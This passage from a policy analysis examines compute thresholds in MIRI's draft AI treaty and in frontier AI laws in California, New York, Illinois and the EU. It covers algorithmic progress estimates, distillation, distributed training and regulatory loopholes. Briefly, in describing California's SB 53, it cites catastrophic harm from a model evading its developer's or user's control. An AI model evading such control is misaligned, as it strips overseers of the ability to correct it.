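Other proposals set much higher ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four ban training runs outright above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The highest threshold comes from another proposal by Miotti and is a thousand times his 2023 figure. That proposal also bans clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. A cluster running at that limit would take about three years to reach the training ceiling, close to the two years in MIRI's draft, although MIRI's speed limit applies only to unmonitored clusters.

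*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on enforcement than on where to set the ceiling. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a common choice in other proposals. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine chip tracking and export controls with limits built into the hardware, so that a cluster could shut down automatically when a training run exceeded the limit. The mechanism would have to distinguish training from inference to avoid stopping permitted uses as well. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than inference because today's training needs to move far more data between chips.

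The Pause Button paper also proposes a way to choose the next threshold, which MIRI leaves largely to its technical body. Experts would give new models a broad set of tests and lower the ceiling whenever a model matched earlier results with less computation. If a model did as well as its predecessor on a third of the FLOP, for instance, they might cut the ceiling to a third of its previous level. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust such tests to reveal every danger, so they would base the ban on the compute limit and use the tests only to recalibrate it, with a wide safety margin because testing is still imprecise.

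Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. The limit was meant to hinder work on larger warheads, and it applied to tests, much as the compute ceiling applies to training and not to finished models. A numerical limit also leaves less room for disagreement about its meaning than a term like "law enforcement" in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although states could still dispute a measurement.

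Kilotons are a closer proxy for harm than FLOP. They measure destructive power directly, so a more efficient bomb design doesn't change how much a 150-kiloton explosion destroys. FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, and the same amount can produce a much more capable model a few years later. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the paper also cites, is a better comparison for the height of MIRI's ceiling. Its limits on warships were low enough that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of them. MIRI's ceiling is also below the compute used to train existing models, but the draft treaty doesn't require anyone to scrap them.

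### Cost, benefits, state power and political will

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would hurt the AI industry and financial markets. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that owners would keep their property and could still sell access to existing models, and that cheaper plans would not stop superintelligence. Their main argument is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field.

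The case for such a ban depends largely on whether one believes a number like that. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure that the benefits of even milder proposals to "pace" AI development would exceed the costs. They want policies that would cost little or be useful even if the dangers never appeared. A ban on nearly all large training runs could not meet that standard. Some of MIRI's preparations might, and Barnett argues that governments can keep the option of a later halt at a relatively small cost today.

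The ban would also give up whatever good the forbidden models might have done. MIRI agrees that a ceiling set too low would waste a great deal of value. It responds that people would keep today's models and could get exemptions for specialized ones, in medicine for example. These measures cover benefits that people can already identify in a particular field, but they can't replace a more capable general model that might have helped in many fields at once. MIRI doesn't claim they can, but it thinks the risk outweighs the loss.

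The treaty would also have governments monitor data centers and keep track of researchers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could abuse this power. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict sensitive exports, and that narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control could limit abuse. This reply is less reassuring for countries outside the Executive Council, whose developers would need American and Chinese approval for fairly small runs. Fist and colleagues similarly worry that a new regulator might concentrate power in a few companies.

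The authors concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign the treaty. They think leaders would act if they understood the risk, and they propose starting with shared information and hotlines, then moving to binding limits. MIRI's *Summary* adds that political will often looks absent until a crisis or near miss produces it.

Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But wanting safety rules is very different from wanting this treaty, and Wiblin expects that Congress would struggle to override a presidential veto even of a strong domestic law.

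Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote a risk assessment for the American government, think a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they predict that a deadly AI disaster will push Trump and Xi into direct negotiations instead. Their view overlaps with MIRI's, since both expect a crisis to change minds and a deal between presidents could use the same compute ceiling.

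The brothers also object that nobody yet has the technology to check whether China has stopped. Scher and colleagues agree that secure monitoring built into chips may be two to five years away. Until it arrives, their draft would put inspectors inside the data centers and require owners to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors couldn't determine.

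## GPT-5 and other models that strain compute as a measure of danger

A ceiling on training computation makes sense only if smaller training runs produce weaker models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a prominent exception. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and the chips behind them, says in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year.

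GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a single scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 equals about a year of progress.

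### How Epoch compared the two models

OpenAI hasn't published the training computation of either model. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona and an outside estimate to guess that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of the chips' peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. These figures give a total of about 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

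Epoch AI earlier estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP by working backward from its benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use this method for "reasoning" models, which can raise their scores by computing for longer before they answer.

The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute is based on how OpenAI probably built it, not on an exact FLOP count. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length, which made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could now cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. In its example, a company that once needed to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend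 $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on large models take longer, good post-training data was scarce, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

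Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation overall, including experiments. A ceiling on individual runs doesn't limit the total computation used to develop a model.

A ceiling set between the training compute of GPT-5 and that of GPT-4.5 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. A much lower ceiling, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, would almost certainly have banned both. GPT-5 is therefore mainly a problem for ceilings near the training compute of the best models.

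GPT-5 may also have been a temporary exception. Developers could expand post-training without adding much to total compute because it had been such a small part of the total. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch thought developers would reach that point within about a year, and expected GPT-6, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

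### Why a small training run can be enough

Better algorithms and data let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of computation to train, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ho suspects that most of the recent gains came from better data. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with AI and tailor it to the tasks they want models to do.

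Computation at inference can substitute for computation in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, can answer with or without reasoning at length first. It scores 50 with reasoning and 41 without on an index that averages ten benchmarks, according to the discussion of Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Both scores come from the same training run, so a training threshold would treat the two modes identically.

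Reasoning costs money each time somebody uses it, which might limit the danger. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, thinks these costs matter for the most valuable work models can do now. But he agrees with Scher that the tasks models complete today are cheap to run, and that the cost would hardly matter if one of them were catastrophic. Barnett adds that if dangerous results took a lot of inference, people might only be able to get them on large clusters, which governments would already be watching. Inspectors would still need a rule against that inference, which a training ceiling doesn't provide.

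Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of a language model called BERT while using 3 percent of its training computation. A threshold that counts only the small model's training run misses most of the computation that went into the model. Epoch AI leaves open whether the larger model's training should count too.

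Distillation reproduces an existing ability with less compute, but Ho notes that it doesn't by itself let anyone exceed the best model already trained. If every country obeyed a ceiling, distillers would have no new, stronger models to copy. They could still copy the old ones, which MIRI's draft leaves in circulation.

Spreading training over many small sites makes it harder to find without reducing the total computation. In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange updates, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps between exchanges, so slower connections will do. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief system architect explained that the company already had to use several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one was large enough. A secret run would need far smaller clusters, and Barnett points out that leading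 companies and smaller groups keep publishing research that makes such runs more efficient.

### How fast the required computation falls

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is that the training computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and other researchers, who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The calculation also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

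Ho and colleagues got a higher figure in December 2025. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, σ:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models gave each model a value of C, which they then related to its training computation F:

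C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models were used to separate the two, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ only in the computation used. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

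The answer depends heavily on which model family k is taken from. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The calculation leaves out distilled models.

By these figures, a perfectly enforced ceiling on computation might slow progress by a little under half if research continued as before. Better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 a year, compared with 0.55 for the best models without a ceiling. In about two years, the best legal model could still improve by as much as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

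Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, studied catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the training computation needed to reproduce a known ability falls. For each of a dozen levels on the benchmark index, he found the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The required computation fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 in an average using weights he chose himself.

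The individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 to about 30,000, and several ran through only two models. Shah took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had exaggerated the result, since almost anyone could match them with less compute. After Scher removed both and got factors of 16 and 44, Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thinks the method overestimates catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but he agrees that a factor of 3 is too low. Scher's guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that it was between 2 and 200. Ho's guess in the Epoch AI article is a factor of 10, with a range from 2 to 50.

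Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. It will fit under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP once the compute it requires has fallen by a factor of 100. If that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, this will take log(100) / log(r) years.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
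| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

After two years at the fastest rate, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could complete the training in about 20 days at full speed.

The fastest rates apply best to capabilities that some model already has. Developers catch up quickly because they know the goal is possible, learn how others reached it and can distill the leading model. Nobody would have those advantages for a capability that no model had reached when the ban began, so the slower rates seem a better guide for such capabilities.

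A compute ceiling could also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab report that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. Some methods also help more in larger runs. Ho cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, the computation saved in the largest models exaggerates what a developer could save under a low ceiling. But the experiment was tiny by current standards, and Ho notes that models have recently improved a great deal without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is the easier explanation, and a compute ceiling does little to stop people from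 improving data.

### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, regulators can apply a compute limit before a model exists, without having to predict what will go wrong. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered measuring how fast chips read memory or exchange data, which affects what a cluster can train, but decided that these figures were too complicated and variable to trigger a ban.

Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold applies to few developers. In 2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 may have reached that level, but Epoch couldn't tell, largely because companies hadn't published enough information. Mandatory reporting would solve that problem. More compute goes with greater ability when the method stays the same, as it did within the Llama families. The relation is weaker between models from different years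 or with different kinds of post-training.

Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and using other evidence to decide what happens next. Flagging a harmless model is tolerable in a filter because its developer only has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas under a ban the developer can't train the model without an exemption. Both a filter and a ban miss dangerous models below the threshold, so efficient models like GPT-5 undermine both equally.

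Lowering the threshold regularly, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would catch more of them, but the reductions would soon become drastic. To keep up with a factor of 16 a year, MIRI's ceiling would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 6 × 10^22 after one year and 4 × 10^21 after two. The second figure is less than DeepSeek used for V3's post-training alone. The United States and China would have to agree to every lasting reduction, and inspectors would have to find smaller clusters each time.

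New capabilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that whatever the best models can do will probably be widely available within a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A threshold could delay the first dangerous model, but it could do little about the copies and cheaper imitations that followed.

### Which kinds of erosion governments could reverse

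Barnett (August 2026) considers which developments would cost governments the option of restraining AI, and how hard each would be to undo. Four of them erode training thresholds:

| Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible to reverse |
| New paradigms and inference scaling | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Distributed training | Difficult to reverse |
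| Failure of restrictions on research | Difficult to reverse |

He rates none of the four as "reversible", a label he gives to some political obstacles, such as AI companies' influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections. These ratings are his own judgments, but the pattern is plausible, since thousands of engineers would still know a published training method even if governments later agreed to inspections.

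Engineers wouldn't forget how to train across many sites either, but governments would have more ways to respond. They could lower the number of chips allowed in an unmonitored cluster or have intelligence agencies look for secret training runs. Lower limits would require more intrusive inspections, since officials would have to track more owners of small clusters. Restrictions on research could fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, and Barnett thinks this failure could lead to the other three developments.

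Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He doesn't predict when that might happen, and he doubts that governments would recognize the point of no return before passing it.

He therefore advises them to act early. The estimates of algorithmic progress give some idea of how much protection they would lose by waiting. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls sixfold each year, adopting a ceiling a year late gives the same protection as adopting one six times higher on time.

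## Frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws that use training compute as a first test of which models to regulate. The laws place duties on the developer of a model above the threshold, but none forbids training it. Their drafters had to decide what compute counts toward the threshold and who is responsible for a model that several companies have worked on, and anyone drafting a ban would face the same choices.

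### Executive Order 14110

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Illinois later matched that figure, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

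For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the reporting threshold was only 10^23 operations. Such a model might help somebody design a more dangerous virus, but it would have fallen below the general threshold of 10^26 because these models are usually much smaller than the leading language models. The word "primarily" left a gap, since a developer who mixed the same sequences into a much larger quantity of ordinary text would have had to report only above the general threshold.

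President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The states later copied the general threshold but left out the biological one. Their laws cover only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they don't cover a specialized biology model, however much computation was used to train it.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold includes integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), so a developer can't avoid it by changing the number format, as it might have under Miotti's 2023 treaty.

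The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages, as it could under MIRI's draft.

SB 53 doesn't mention computation used to generate training data. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to generate worked examples with an old model, and 8 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. The European Commission's method would give a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but if only the training counts, the new model is below California's threshold. The statute lists what the total "shall include", so a court could still count the data generation. The developer has to decide whether to comply before any court rules on the question.

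A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any risks they find in using their own models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition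 covers only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but the attorney general could not seek that penalty if it failed to do so.

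### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this test with California's definitions. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

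Dropping the cost test made little difference at first. MIRI's estimate implies that a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $100 million anyway. But as chips get cheaper, such a run will cost less, and the original RAISE Act would have stopped covering it.

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois and New York both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no earlier state law required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

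Both laws also contain a requirement worded as a prohibition. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details, but doesn't have to show that the model is safe. In New York, a company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the requirement covers.

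New York's penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law doesn't define. A court could probably work out what the legislators meant, but a country accused of violating a treaty could make more use of such a mistake in its defense.

New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. New York and Illinois both define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group, so their rules for frontier developers don't cover government laboratories. That exclusion may be sensible in state law, but an international ban would have to cover governments above all.

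The three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people there can use, wherever it is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the threshold excludes most of the world's developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it on outside estimates.

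### The European Union's two thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, the first question is whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and a wide range of abilities. It sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission added one in its guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

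The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large data set. By the standard formula, training such a model would use about 17 trillion tokens. The compute threshold is only a guide, since a model above it may be too specialized to qualify and one below it may be general enough. When the guidelines came out in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

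Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, including adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and protection against theft. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

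The developer can rebut that presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end; otherwise they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission therefore needs only a FLOP count to begin, and the developer has to supply the evidence about capabilities.

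The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider. Besides training compute, the criteria include:

- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the data set;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
- benchmark results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
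- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

This route could cover an efficient model like GPT-5 even if it fell below the threshold. But most of these criteria can be applied only to a finished model, and the last only to one that thousands of businesses already use, so they would be of little help in deciding whether to let a training run begin.

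The EU rules also apply only if a company puts its model on the European market. This includes some internal uses, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. The rules might not cover a laboratory that kept a powerful model only for its own research. California's definition applies from the start of training and covers risks from internal use, so it is a better starting point for a ban on development.

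### Why the thresholds may rise

None of these FLOP thresholds appears to have changed in 2026. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Verification is hard today. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute has such a wide range that outsiders can't be sure even that model passed 10^26 FLOP.

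The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold without a new vote on the whole law, and requires it to do so when technology makes this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the following months. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments that took effect on 27 July mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

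An update would probably raise the threshold, because the EU's test compares a model with the most advanced ones and California's review is supposed to keep its definition at "the frontier". As developers use more computation, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

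A ban meant to prevent a particular level of danger would need to lower its compute limit over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. If a treaty borrowed California's review clause, officials would instead keep raising the limit to follow the leading models, and developers could train increasingly dangerous models without exceeding it.

### A small firm fine-tunes an open model

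Suppose a firm with a few dozen employees downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The firm fine-tunes it for its own customers using 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take about a month on 16 H100s running at half speed. The last column of the table shows how much fine-tuning would change the firm's legal position.

| Law or draft | Original model | The firm's version | Amount that would change this |
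|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Not covered | Not covered | About 10^26 |
| Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | 7 × 10^25 or 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No report | No report | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | No duties as a model provider | More than 10^25 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Legal, if it predates the treaty | Needs approval | More than 10^23 (banned) |

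Under the state laws, the fine-tuned model's total is 3.002 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the 10^26 threshold. The firm could exceed the threshold by adding another 7 × 10^25. Even then, it might not be a frontier developer in California or New York, which define the term as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. That seems to mean the firm's own computation. Illinois omits those words, so the original developer's computation might count toward the firm's total.

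An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself be covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm in the example would have escaped that rule too, because the original model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

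The original model would have fallen below the executive order's general threshold. If its developer had trained it mainly on biological sequences, it would have exceeded the lower threshold for such models by a factor of 300.

In the EU, the original developer has the full set of duties even though it gave the model away, because the exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. The firm would become the provider of a new model only if its changes took more than a third of the original training compute, here 10^25 FLOP. If the firm couldn't know or estimate the original figure, fixed thresholds would apply instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold for a model with systemic risk as a third of 10^25 FLOP.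 The firm's run is far below both thresholds.

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). When the original developer modifies its own model, the result still counts as the same model. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. But if the Commission follows them, another company could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to modify this model, nearly three times the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, without becoming a provider. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

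The firm could have far more responsibility if the original developer had explicitly excluded use in the EU. A company that built the model into a product for the European market would then become its provider. Even a small firm that could never have afforded to train such a model might be responsible for the model's systemic risks.

Regulators can't infer much about how a model changed from the amount of computation used to fine-tune it. The firm used more than three times as much as DeepSeek used for all of V3's post-training. That may be enough to add a dangerous skill or remove safeguards, yet no enacted law in the table would treat the result as a new model. MIRI's draft would, but it would also require the firm to seek American and Chinese approval even if it had only fine-tuned the model for customer service.

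### Regulating large developers instead of models

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and it is stricter for those with higher revenue. Lawmakers could drop the compute test and regulate large AI developers whatever models they train.

The argument for basing rules on a company's yearly research spending is that the final training run is a small part of what makes its models capable. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI throughout, even if GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. Auditors already check company accounts, and a company can't change its total spending by splitting one training run into several. Many of the duties in these laws, such as protecting whistleblowers and securing model weights, also concern the company as a whole.

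A developer test also spares small firms, which California's Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening" while they remained behind the frontier. But revenue is a poor way to identify the companies that train leading models. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train such a model before it sold anything, and SB 53 wouldn't treat it as large until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Research spending would be a better measure, though it still wouldn't cover a small group that copied a large company's model or found a much cheaper way to train one. The Legislature concedes in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and California may then need more laws.

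The argument for regulating developers by size seems strong for a reporting law, because the few companies most likely to build dangerous models first are also the ones best able to afford audits. It is weaker for a ban, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company trains it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has no exemption for small producers of nerve gas. A test based on revenue or spending would also be hard to apply to governments, since a military laboratory has no sales and its budget may be secret.

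### The cost of putting the threshold in the wrong place

If a harmless model crosses one of these thresholds, its developer wastes some money on reports, tests or an audit. In the EU, the developer may persuade the Commission to lift the extra duties. Under a ban, nobody would have the test results needed to show that the ban was unnecessary.

A threshold that misses a dangerous model is also easier to correct in a reporting law than in a ban on development. If a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk, and the duties that follow can still do some good. A ban would by then have failed to prevent the model from being built.

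The EU has a power close to prohibition. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has to decide to act against a particular model, and can first examine what the model does, so crossing 10^25 FLOP in training doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

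A threshold that triggers paperwork doesn't need much justification, so legislators could choose a round number on thin evidence. New York and Illinois followed California in using 10^26 operations, the figure from the executive order, and none of the three statutes explains why that amount of computation marks the start of serious danger. A treaty that made it a crime to train a model above that threshold would need much stronger justification.

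## AI techniques and AI-automated AI research

Better training methods can defeat a ceiling on computation, so MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research.

### Article VIII of MIRI's draft

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of the treaty. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs;
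- methods for training outside monitored facilities, such as across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The draft allows research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

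The treaty's technical body would class restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work, but their government would have to monitor it and open it to review. Governments would have to stop prohibited work, and could not support it anywhere by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The draft lists so many kinds of support because a company in one country might employ someone in a second country to run chips in a third.

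Article VIII leaves it to a Research Controls division, in which every member state has a representative, to decide which research belongs in which class. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could change them, though the United States or China could veto a change.

It would have to interpret "significantly" and "dramatically", for which the draft gives no figure. It would also have to decide whether the ban covers methods for running a model, because the list mentions only methods for training one. The authors' notes say the ban should cover better inference algorithms too, and the general words at the start of the article may be wide enough to include them, but a developer could dispute that.

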